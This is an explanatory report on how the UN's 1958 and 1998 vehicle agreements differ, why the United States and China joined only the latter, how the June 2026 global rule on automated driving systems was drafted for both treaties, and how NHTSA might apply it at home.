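# The United States and China in UN vehicle rulemaking: the 1958 and 1998 Agreements and the global rule on automated driving

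## Two ways to certify a car, and two treaties (1958 to 2000)

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is where governments write common technical rules for cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles and their parts. It is known as WP.29 because it began as a numbered UN working party. It meets in Geneva every March, June and November under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which the United Nations founded in 1947 to help rebuild Europe. Countries from every region now take part, and the UNECE (2019) handbook describes WP.29 as the only global forum for harmonizing vehicle regulations.

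Most of WP.29's work falls under two treaties. Contracting parties to the 1958 Agreement, which include the EU as well as states, adopt UN Regulations and accept one another's approvals of vehicles and parts that meet them. Parties to the 1998 Agreement agree on global technical regulations (GTRs), which take effect only when a country writes them into its own law. The United States and China belong to the 1998 Agreement but not the 1958 one. WP.29 therefore adopted its June 2026 rules for driverless cars as two matching texts, one under each treaty. The divide exists partly because governments differ in how they check that a car meets the rules.

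### One brake system, two procedures

The UN rule for the brakes of a new passenger car is Regulation No. 13-H. The American rule is No. 135 of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

In a country that uses type approval, a carmaker needs a government certificate before it sells the first car. Under the current text of the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016), the maker submits an application and an information document describing the brakes to the approval authority of a country that applies Regulation 13-H. The authority may leave the testing to a "technical service", a laboratory that it has assessed and designated. According to *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the international federation of carmakers, that laboratory may be in another country and may run the tests on the maker's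 premises.

Because the test covers only a sample, the authority must also satisfy itself that the factory can keep making the same product before it grants the approval. It may accept the maker's certification to ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, as evidence. It also agrees a written control plan with the maker. Once production starts, the maker certifies that each car is identical to the approved type, repeats the agreed checks at set intervals and keeps the results for up to ten years. The authority can inspect these controls at any plant.

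Suppose another country then finds cars on sale whose brakes fall short of Regulation 13-H. Its government reports this to the authority that issued the approval, which must make sure the maker corrects the fault. If the fault isn't corrected within three months, the issuing country must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. It can extend this deadline by up to three months if no other party objects. In the meantime, other governments may ban the sale of the cars after considering the effect on safety.

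In the United States, the same maker tests its brakes against FMVSS 135, certifies that they comply and starts selling without prior government approval. The 1958 Agreement describes this method, self-certification, as one "without any preliminary administrative control", with the authorities making random checks on the market afterwards. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for American carmakers, objects that the name is misleading because the government tests vehicles already on sale and makers have a legal duty to report safety problems. NHTSA buys cars and tests them. When one fails, the agency investigates and can order the maker to recall the cars already sold.

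The two procedures place the burden of proof differently. A European maker has to convince an authority before it can sell a car, and until it does, the authority need not prove anything. An American maker certifies its own cars, and if it disputes a fault, NHTSA has to prove it. Authorities on both sides monitor the market afterwards, but only the European procedure requires the state to act before the first sale. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* draws the same contrast.

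Because of this timing, type approval costs the maker money in the months before launch, for laboratory time, factory assessments and paperwork. A maker that exports recovers some of this, because one approval is valid in every country that applies the regulation. OICA lists the saving from not repeating tests as a main benefit of the 1958 Agreement but does not quantify it. A self-certifying maker does not have to wait for an official, but it risks a larger bill later if it has to recall several years' production. The government's costs also differ, because an approval authority examines every type submitted to it, whereas an agency that buys cars for testing can check only as many as its budget allows.

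The two systems fail in different ways. Under type approval, the tested sample may be better than the cars produced later, or a lenient authority may pass a poor design that other countries must then accept. Authorities also do not always follow the 1958 Agreement's procedures. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks regulations, summarises one analysis of goods-vehicle approvals under eight UN Regulations, including No. 13 on heavy-vehicle brakes. The analysis found procedural breaches, including invalid manufacturer codes. These faults in the documents do not prove that any brake was unsafe, but other governments rely on the documents. The weakness of self-certification is that customers are already driving faulty cars by the time the faults are discovered.

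Which method gives safer cars remains an open question. Comparing national death rates would not answer it, because countries also differ in traffic, vehicle fleets, drivers and seat belt use. NHTSA listed these differences in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal, to explain why countries' safety needs vary. A researcher would also have to separate the effect of the certification method from that of the standard's strictness, since a strict brake rule under one system may well give safer cars than a lax one under the other. The 1998 Agreement defines both methods in an annex and leaves the choice to each country, without ranking them.

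### The 1958 Agreement

West Germany proposed a treaty on the approval of vehicle parts in March 1958, and governments concluded it on the 20th of that month (UNECE, 2000). It came into force in June 1959. The first regulation under it dealt with headlamps.

A new UN Regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present and voting, and at least half of all parties must attend. The threshold was two-thirds until the treaty's third revision took effect in September 2017. Each country has one vote, but the EU may cast its member states' votes together. The United Nations lists 60 parties, 24 of them EU member states, so the EU can block any proposal by itself. After the vote, the parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

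No party has to apply a regulation just because the others adopted it. A government can notify its disagreement, or agree to the text and still decline to apply it. A new party can declare on joining that it will apply only some of the existing regulations, or none. Japan joined in 1998 and took on five, including 13-H on car brakes. A country can also start applying a regulation later, on sixty days' notice, or stop on a year's notice. However, a country that does not apply a regulation cannot vote on its amendments.

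The central duty of parties that apply a UN regulation is mutual recognition. Under Article 3, they must accept approvals from any other party "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". A brake system with a German approval under the latest version of Regulation 13-H is therefore lawful in Japan. Japan may keep its own brake standard as an alternative, but it cannot reject an approved product for failing the national test.

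The EU has gone furthest in building its law on this system. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), a single 2009 EU regulation made it possible to repeal more than 50 directives and replace them with UN Regulations.

### Why Washington stayed out

The United States took part in WP.29 for decades without joining the 1958 Agreement. NHTSA gave two reasons in an August 2000 Federal Register footnote. One was that WP.29 had been mainly a forum for common European rules, where developing motor vehicle safety regulations was not feasible. The other was that NHTSA's enforcement procedures kept it from accepting the duty of mutual recognition.

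The footnote does not explain the second reason, but the two procedures suggest the problem was that NHTSA would have had to give up part of its direct control over manufacturers. When NHTSA finds a faulty brake, it deals with the company that certified it. Under the 1958 system, a car with a valid foreign approval already counts as meeting national law, and a government that finds a fault turns first to the foreign authority that issued the approval.

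OICA takes the view that a self-certifying country could join perfectly well. The treaty has recognised self-certification as an alternative since its revision in 1995, the federation points out, and such a country would only have to accept approval certificates as proof of compliance. OICA is right about the text, and South Korea later joined on that footing. Yet accepting a foreign certificate as proof is exactly the obligation that NHTSA considered incompatible with its procedures. (OICA's members also stand to gain from wider recognition of approvals, so one would expect them to see fewer obstacles.)

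The United States could in theory have joined the 1958 Agreement without applying any of its regulations. It could then have voted on new regulations, but not on amendments to the more than one hundred that already existed by the late 1990s.

Staying out of the 1958 Agreement increasingly put the United States at a disadvantage. In *Agency Priorities and Public Participation in the Implementation of the 1998 Agreement* (1999), NHTSA wrote that the lack of a vote had limited American influence on the standards. Countries outside Europe had begun to use the UN Regulations as a reference, which spread European rules instead of American ones. At that time, 55 countries took part in WP.29, and NHTSA counted 28 parties to the 1958 Agreement, all of them European.

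The 1995 revision was meant to make joining easier, but the United States thought it did not go far enough. After talks with the existing parties, it decided that a new, parallel treaty was the best course. NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated for the United States, which led the talks together with the European Community and Japan. The United States was the first country to sign, on 25 June 1998, the day the text opened for signature. It wanted a vote, a leading role in setting the level of vehicle safety worldwide, and a guarantee that American standards would be properly considered in any common rule.

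American consumer and insurance groups warned NHTSA that officials might settle safety rules in Geneva without consulting the American public and then treat the domestic procedure as a formality. They asked for binding rules on consultation. NHTSA refused, saying that it needed flexibility in the early years. It instead issued a policy statement promising to invite written comments twice for each GTR, around the time of the first proposal and again after a working party of experts had recommended a text.

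### What the 1998 Agreement asks of its parties

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) provides for common technical texts but not for mutual recognition. Each party may check compliance in its own way and keep stricter rules.

Countries can bring their existing standards into the process through a list called the Compendium of Candidates. To be listed, a standard needs votes from one-third of the parties, including at least one of the European Community, Japan and the United States. Entries lapse after five years unless the parties renew them. The American brake standard, FMVSS 135, is on the list, and in September 2025 the United States proposed keeping it there for another five years, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

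A GTR can merge existing rules or cover a new subject. Either way, a working party drafts it and sends a written report with its reasons to the Executive Committee, on which all parties sit. For new subjects, the experts must consider technical and economic feasibility, whether other approaches would achieve more for the money, and whether the same text could become a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement. The negotiators thus foresaw that one text might serve both treaties.

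The committee decides by consensus, meaning that no party present and voting objects. At least half of the parties must be present, and an abstention counts as not voting. One country can therefore block a GTR that all the others want, but it must send the UN Secretary-General a written explanation within 60 days, or its objection counts as a vote in favour. A text that passes goes into the Global Registry, the official list of established GTRs.

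What follows depends on how a country voted. A party that abstained or stayed away owes nothing further. A party that voted yes has duties under Article 7:

- It must submit the GTR to whatever process it uses to adopt such rules into its own law, and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously".
- If it adopts the GTR, it notifies the Secretary-General within 60 days of deciding and gives the date on which it will begin to apply the rule.
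- If it decides against adoption, it has the same 60 days to report this with its reasons.
- If it has done neither a year after the GTR entered the Registry, it has 60 days to file a status report with the steps taken so far and an expected date of decision. It files another for each further year without a decision.

A government that votes for a GTR must start its domestic process for adopting it, but Article 7 sets no deadline for a decision. The government could file yearly reports for a long time without breaking the treaty, and it may also reject the GTR. NHTSA explained in the Federal Register that a yes vote would probably lead to a notice of proposed rulemaking, or an advance notice of one, and that any resulting standard would still have to satisfy the Vehicle Safety Act. Some governments do file the reports, including the United States and China, which both reported on their implementation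 of GTRs in November 2024.

The 1998 Agreement was slow to take effect. It could have entered into force with five parties if they had included the European Community, Japan and the United States, but the Community did not complete its approval within the fifteen months allowed. After that, the treaty needed eight parties. Russia became the eighth on 26 July 2000, and the agreement entered into force on 25 August.

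### China joins, and the lines cross

China accepted the 1998 Agreement on 10 October 2000, less than seven weeks later. The depositary's record for the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* shows one declaration with the acceptance, extending the treaty to Hong Kong and Macao. China made no reservation and gave no reasons. Membership took effect on 9 December under the treaty's sixty-day rule. Joining committed China to very little at first, because the Global Registry was still empty and China would take on the Article 7 duties only for GTRs it voted for.

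China checks cars before sale but has stayed out of the 1958 Agreement, so whether a country uses type approval does not by itself determine which agreement it joins. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology admits each vehicle model before it goes on sale, on the basis of Chinese standards such as GB 44721-2026 on automated driving. NHTSA's problem with enforcement therefore cannot explain China's absence. A more likely obstacle is mutual recognition, because for each UN Regulation it applied, China would have to accept approvals granted abroad. This is an inference from the treaty's text, and China has not stated it as its position.

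Other countries do the reverse. The table shows the year each party joined, according to the UN's lists.

| Party | Check before sale | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | by the maker | not a party | 1999 |
| Canada | by the maker | not a party | 1999 |
| South Korea | by the maker | 2004 | 2000 |
| China | by the government | not a party | 2000 |
| European Union | by a government | 1998 | 2000 |
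| Japan | by the government | 1998 | 1999 |
| Australia | issues no UN type approvals | 2000 | 2008 |

Australia joined the 1958 Agreement in February 2000 with a declaration that none of the regulations would bind it until further notice, and it kept to this for many years. In March 2025 its delegate told WP.29 that the country had started to apply a number of UN Regulations in December 2024, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The chair then reminded the parties of their mutual recognition obligations. Australia accepts other countries' certificates, but in January 2026 its delegate still described it as a party that does not issue type approvals, according to a meeting report reproduced under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

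Sources disagree about how South Korea certifies cars. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026) lists it among the "type-approval jurisdictions" that use UN Regulations, but the contents page of the forum's handbook (UNECE, 2012) lists a section on Korea's "Self Certification System" under its Automobile Management Act. The handbook is older but much more specific, since it ties the system to a named Korean law, while the blog sorts countries by treaty in a single line. South Korea thus appears to combine self-certification with membership of both agreements. When it joined the 1958 Agreement in 2004, it declared, like Australia, that it was bound by none of the regulations, which left it free to adopt them one at a time.

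A country can apply UN Regulations without joining the 1958 Agreement. According to another report on GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 noted in March 2013 that Canada, which has never joined, was voluntarily applying some of them. Canada had no obligation to recognize approvals issued by the Agreement's members.

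## One driverless-car rule drafted for both treaties (2018 to July 2026)

Earlier UN rules on automation were adopted only under the 1958 Agreement. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, and No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. An approval under either had no legal force in the United States or China. The two countries' private fleets of robotaxis (driverless taxis) more than doubled in 2025 to a combined 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers feared that some markets would shut out vehicles developed for others.

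A robotaxi needs an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, with no human supervising the road. The text of No. 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, distinguishes an ADS from driver assistance. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving, because only it can handle every situation reasonably expected in the conditions its maker designed it for.

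### Six chairs and two drafts

WP.29 began work on automated driving in about 2015, in a group on intelligent transport systems and in its old working party on brakes. In June 2018 it created GRVA, a working party on automated, autonomous and connected vehicles. GRVA's main task was to develop common performance requirements and assessment methods, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An agenda note on GlobalAutoRegs shows that WP.29 was to coordinate possible rules for these vehicles under both treaties.

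A 2019 framework document divided up the work. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a history by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, it covered systems from Level 3 upwards on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A group on functional requirements worked out what an ADS must be able to do, and a group on validation worked out how to check it. The United States co-chaired the functional requirements group. In November 2023 the US delegate presented WP.29 with the document that GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Guidelines for Regulatory Requirements and Verifiable Criteria for ADS Safety Validation* (2023).

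A single informal working group then used this material to draft the legal text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Informal Working Group on Automated Driving Systems* gives its mandate as drafting one GTR and one UN Regulation by mid-2026. Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States each supplied a co-chair. Half of the co-chairs came from countries outside the 1958 Agreement, so neither treaty's members could treat the draft as theirs alone and offer it to the others afterwards.

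The group had four secretaries, from the American Automotive Policy Council, OICA, SAE International and the Japanese standards body JASIC. Carmakers' associations thus helped run the group that wrote the rules for their members, although only governments could vote on the result. Over two years the group held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. Separate GRVA workshops drafted the administrative provisions, and two "ambassadors" kept the workshops and the drafting group in touch.

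GRVA adopted both drafts in January 2026, with some provisions still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark wording that governments have not settled. In May its experts found that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of one working paper, and they had to revise both texts. They also considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. GRVA postponed the question until July, after the vote, noting that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

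### What a manufacturer has to show

A brake rule can specify a test that a car passes or fails. Traffic is too varied for any one test to cover, so the ADS texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's organisation, its safety argument and its reports from the road. Japan's delegate explained this approach in March 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

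The overall standard is that an ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance, discussed in July 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account. Two companies could therefore justify different benchmarks, and whoever examines the evidence would have to judge whether each was demanding enough.

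A company that wants to run robotaxis in the centre of one city first defines the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the system may drive. The regulated driving task covers perception, decisions and control of the vehicle, but not choosing the destination or planning the route. The company must then meet several kinds of requirements.

The company needs a **safety management system**, a set of organised processes for controlling risk from design through to use, which is subject to audit. The draft guidance covers the company's safety policy, organisational responsibilities, staff training, and internal and external communication. An audit can reveal that a company has no reliable way of handling a known fault, but the company also has to test the vehicle because an audit cannot show how the taxi will behave at a particular junction.

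**Simulation, track and road tests.** Simulation lets engineers repeat rare and dangerous situations, but the results depend on the quality of the model. An amendment of 10 June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Track tests put the real vehicle through situations the testers control, and road tests expose it to uncontrolled traffic. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that under the draft GTR authorities would judge whether the test environments were suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The June amendment also clarified that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when such a test is conducted or required.

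The **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its intended use. Sidley calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft. The robotaxi company might claim that its vehicle stays safe when a camera fails, argue that the other sensors cover the same area, and offer test results as evidence. Under another of the June amendments, it must describe how the system responds to failures, for example through redundant parts or by switching off some automated functions.

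The safety case must also cover what happens when the ADS can no longer drive. Both texts distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. If nobody takes over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. A May 2026 edit, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, set the deceleration at 4 m/s² in two rows of an annex table on this fallback. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres.

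The rule's wording on handing control back to a person remains a weak point. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road-safety group ETSC proposed corrections in September 2026. They warned that one of the adopted paragraphs could be misread as requiring the ADS to start a handover whenever the user asks for one. For vehicles that can drive without a fallback user, they wanted the handover to start only if the system could establish that the person was available to drive.

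**Monitoring and data recording.** Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor and report on their performance. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each vehicle also needs a data storage system for automated driving. The final edits made it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators can compare these records with the claims in the safety case.

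This method is poorly suited to "end-to-end" systems, which use one AI model for the whole task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. In October 2026 Japan warned the drafting group that such a system gives limited insight into its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. A manufacturer could still present test statistics, but would find it harder to argue that a particular fault will not recur. The group has left possible requirements for these systems to its second phase of work. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, was similarly cautious about the whole framework. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes it as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

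### Where the texts part

The technical requirements of the GTR and the Regulation match so closely that GRVA could correct the same phrase in both. In May 2026 it changed a few words about where a user must look before taking over, in paragraph 4.2.2.3.8.1 of the GTR and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1 of the Regulation. The section numbers differ by two throughout the main requirements, most likely because the Regulation has extra sections on applying for and granting approval.

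| Subject | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Vehicles | categories 1 and 2 | M1–M3, N1–N3, L6 and L7 |
| Application and approval | no approval procedure | an authority grants approval |
| Performance of the ADS | section 4 | section 6 |
| Duties of the manufacturer | section 5 | section 7 |
| Assessment | section 6 | section 8 |
| Data recording | Annex 6 | Annex 8 |
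| Legal effect | through national law | binding on parties that apply it |

The GTR and the Regulation classify vehicles under different systems. In the GTR, category 1 means vehicles for carrying people and category 2 means vehicles for carrying goods. The Regulation uses the European letters, M for passenger vehicles and N for goods vehicles, and adds L6 and L7 for light four-wheeled vehicles. The addition has had little practical effect so far. IMMA, the motorcycle manufacturers' association, told WP.29 in March 2026 that its members made no automated vehicles in these two categories.

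One of the last edits to the GTR removed a reference in paragraph 6.3.2.2.3 to "the approval authority or its designated technical service", the two bodies that examine a vehicle under the 1958 Agreement. GRVA's May amendment replaced the phrase with "assessment", and the final amendment of 10 June kept the change. The old wording did not fit the United States, which has no approval authority for cars. The new wording allows a government to carry out the assessment before or after sale. The published list of edits to the Regulation contains no such change, since the purpose of that text is approval.

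Approval also raises questions that apply only to the Regulation. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities covered countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving country therefore depends on another government's reading of the safety case. Accepting that reading requires more trust than accepting a brake approval, because two competent authorities are more likely to disagree about a safety argument than about a measured stopping distance.

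The drafting group left several such matters for later, including mutual recognition of safety management systems and whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit, before a manufacturer installs it in a vehicle. Separate approval could spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for each type of vehicle. But in October the United Kingdom and its approval agency warned that it might make legal responsibility unclear and that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle's manufacturer.

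The assessment provisions also need fixing. In September 2026 the United Kingdom compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of the Regulation with the checks in section 8. It found requirements without a specific check, checks without a corresponding requirement, and differences in wording that caused problems. It asked whether the group should align section 8, simplify it or remove it. Until the group decides, two authorities applying the same Regulation could check different things. The draft guidance may reduce the differences, but WP.29 is not due to adopt it until March 2027.

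### What neutrality settled

Canada's delegate told WP.29 in June 2026 that the drafters had respected a "principle of neutrality" and sought the same technical requirements under both agreements. Under this principle, the requirements do not depend on whether a government approves vehicles or lets manufacturers certify their own. A company can therefore organise its safety management, testing and safety case around one set of requirements, whichever agreement a country uses.

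Each government still decides who examines the evidence, when, and how much is enough. It also decides how much of the GTR to adopt. NHTSA wrote in its request for public comments on the draft that parties are expected to start incorporating "parts or all" of it into their national systems. Traffic law also remains national, and manufacturers have to show that their vehicles obey it. A safety case written for Shanghai would therefore need changes before it could support a robotaxi service in Phoenix.

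Even with neutral wording, the requirements are easier to enforce in some countries than in others. NHTSA can buy a car and repeat a brake test, but to check a safety case it would need the manufacturer's documents and staff who could find the gaps in them. An approval authority needs the same documents and expertise, but it can withhold the certificate until the manufacturer answers its questions. A self-certifying country that adopted the GTR would have to decide whether manufacturers must submit the safety case or only keep it ready for inspection.

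The 1958 Agreement's members also received more help than the 1998 Agreement's members in adapting their older rules. On the same day as the ADS votes, the 1958 committee adopted 92 amendments to existing UN Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). These clarify how the older rules apply to vehicles with an ADS, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Regulation 13-H on car brakes was among the rules experts reviewed for this purpose. The amendments do not change American or Chinese standards, so the two countries must make any equivalent changes themselves.

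### The votes of 24 June 2026

The two treaties' committees voted separately. Under the 1998 Agreement, the parties established the GTR by consensus. The session record on GlobalAutoRegs names twelve parties in favour:

- Australia, Canada, China and the European Union
- Japan, Nigeria, Norway and the Russian Federation
- South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States

Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. CTV News reported 13 votes in favour, but the session record is the better source because it lists the parties by name. A single objection, for example from Russia, China or the United States, would have blocked the text.

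After the vote, China's delegate said China was willing to implement the ADS rules and work on them further. The American delegate thanked governments and industry for their contributions, singling out the chair of GRVA and the American Automotive Policy Council. The recorded US remarks include no comparable statement about implementation.

More than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part and voted unanimously for Regulation No. 185, according to CTV News. The European Commission had recommended on 1 June that the EU support both texts. Richard Damm, the chair of GRVA, told AFP that winning over all the large markets had not weakened the safety requirements. This is hard to test so far, because the texts leave much of the required level of safety to the judgment of whoever reads the safety case.

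### Two timetables

GTR No. 26 entered the Global Registry on the day of the vote. No waiting period was needed because a GTR changes domestic law only when a government adopts it, but the domestic duties of the parties that supported it began with the vote.

Regulation No. 185 takes longer because it will bind every party that does not opt out. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026 and notified the parties on 30 July, according to United Nations (2026). The six-month period for objections therefore ends on 30 January 2027. More than one-fifth of the parties would have to object to defeat the Regulation, which means 13 parties whether the treaty has the 60 on the UN's list or the 62 that CTV News reported. The EU's member states could reach this number alone, but the unanimous vote in June makes that unlikely.

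If there are too few objections to block it, the Regulation enters into force on the date of its adoption. UN News predicted in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which contradicts the formal notice. François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, gave AFP the more accurate date of January 2027. He added that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks", but no authority can grant them approval under Regulation No. 185 until it is in force.

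## The United States after its yes vote (January to December 2026)

NHTSA asked the American public for comments on the draft GTR on 23 January 2026, five months before the vote in Geneva. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with existing FMVSS, how adopting them would affect automated driving in the United States, and what data supported or challenged them. NHTSA later extended the deadline by 15 days to 10 March, according to the public transport association APTA (2026).

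Carmakers and parts suppliers urged the government to vote yes. They and the other commenters disagreed much more about what NHTSA should do with the GTR afterwards.

### What the commenters wanted

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, along with suppliers and developers of autonomous vehicles. It supported the GTR but objected to much of its content. Under one paragraph of the draft, the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance replied that no driving system can meet an absolute rule, because other road users are unpredictable and a moving car needs distance to stop. The word "cause" arguably excludes many such crashes already, but somebody would still have to decide what caused each one. The Alliance also doubted that a federal standard could require an ADS to obey traffic rules, since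 states and cities write those rules, which often call for judgment.

The Alliance's other main objection was to the "competent and careful human driver" standard, which nobody has yet defined in measurable terms. It preferred "absence of unreasonable risk" as the general standard, which is no easier to measure but is already used in American law. Consumer Reports (2026) explained that unreasonable risk is part of the legal definition of motor vehicle safety, and that NHTSA applies it mainly when investigating vehicles already on the road.

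Litigation in the United States gives carmakers another reason to be wary of safety cases. Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, so they could use an engineer's record of a system's remaining risks as evidence against the company. The Alliance asked NHTSA to protect internal safety analyses from this use.

Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy group, liked the safety case but warned that under self-certification, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody outside the company evaluated the evidence. The manufacturer alone would then decide whether its system was safe enough. The group wanted NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. It also asked for reports of the miles driven with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without them. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 68%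 wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars.

AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, went further and asked NHTSA to require advance approval of safety cases, third-party review and published summaries. It also wanted countries to recognise one another's findings about what an ADS can do.

The Alliance also saw an advantage in some reciprocity between the two treaties' members. It suggested that NHTSA could assess vehicles under voluntary standards or its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers, and that other countries might then accept the results. The United States had stayed out of the 1958 Agreement because of mutual recognition, and neither group asked it to join now.

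Technology companies were more guarded. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), whose members include companies that deploy ADS, asked NHTSA to check that the safety case and reporting provisions fitted American law, and to leave privacy to existing statutes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo and Tesla asked the Senate on 4 February for federal safety standards to deal with the differences between state rules. SAFE (2026), an energy-security group, worried that standardised access to vehicle data could help foreign surveillance and reverse engineering.

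### Why a safety case makes a poor federal standard

Under section 30111 of title 49 of the US Code, an FMVSS must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, adds that the test procedures must be objective and enable a manufacturer to make sure its vehicle complies.

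For example, the US brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a parking brake to hold a car still for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill. The manufacturer and NHTSA can both run this test, and the car fails if it rolls, regardless of who runs it.

If NHTSA instead wrote a standard requiring every ADS to have a safety case that demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk, a maker could certify in good faith that its argument was sound, and NHTSA's reviewers could later find it weak. Compliance would depend on who reviewed the argument, so the maker could not know beforehand whether it complied.

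NHTSA could avoid this problem by requiring only that a safety case contain certain parts, such as a system description, a list of hazards and test results, because anyone can check whether a document has them. But a safety case with a bad argument would also comply, and the standard would regulate paperwork instead of the vehicle. The Alliance argues that document requirements cannot satisfy section 30111 because the law requires standards about vehicle performance.

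The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but its critics partly agree with it on this point. Consumer Reports also asked for objective criteria that manufacturers could use to certify their vehicles and NHTSA could use to check them. Sidley noted that the draft GTR sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements and predicted that the United States would "almost certainly" not write the UN text into its regulations.

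### Ways to use the GTR anyway

The United States could turn parts of the GTR into tests of behaviour. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A standard could specify the bus, its signals, the approach speed and the point by which the car must stop. A manufacturer could then run that test and certify the result.

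But such tests cover only the situations on the list. Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, a fault that a school bus test would not have revealed. NHTSA could add a construction zone test, but each new test would cover only a fault that someone had already thought of. The GTR requires a safety case so that the company has to look for faults that no one has thought of yet.

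NHTSA could also require companies to keep or file safety cases under an ordinary regulation, separate from the FMVSS. The Alliance favours this route, with audits and document reviews instead of approval before deployment. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes, is a precedent. From June to December 2025 the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026 its contacts with the companies had contributed to the opening of seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. A reporting duty can therefore lead to enforcement even though it sets no level of performance. If safety cases were on file, investigators could also compare each crash with what the company had claimed. Consumer Reports' objection would still apply, however, unless NHTSA had the staff to read the filings.

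Independent assessment would face that objection more directly. The Alliance wrote in February that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to approve safety cases before deployment, and called such approval a form of type approval. GRVA's edit in May weakened the objection by letting each government decide when the assessment takes place. NHTSA could, for example, require an outside expert's report without giving itself the power to block sales.

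It would still have to define who counts as independent. The Alliance wants manufacturers to be able to use their own staff if those staff work separately from the developers, and asks who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a system that later proved unsafe.

Finally, the United States could adopt only the parts of the global rule that fit its own system. It might adopt the data recording rules and some behaviour tests, and explain to WP.29 in writing why it had left out the rest. This would be easier to defend in law, but a safety case prepared for Europe would have no formal standing in the United States.

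These approaches can be combined, and the Alliance recommends putting some of the GTR's provisions in standards and the rest in other regulations. Combining behaviour tests with a duty to file the safety case seems to fit existing law best. Any version would need a cost-benefit analysis, and the GTR is little help with that because, as the Alliance points out, its preamble states that quantitative data on costs are lacking.

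### What NHTSA has done

NHTSA has been trying to define the safety of automated driving for years. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess this safety objectively. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Participants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases, and reported regularly to the agency. In return, some could have obtained exemptions from FMVSS.

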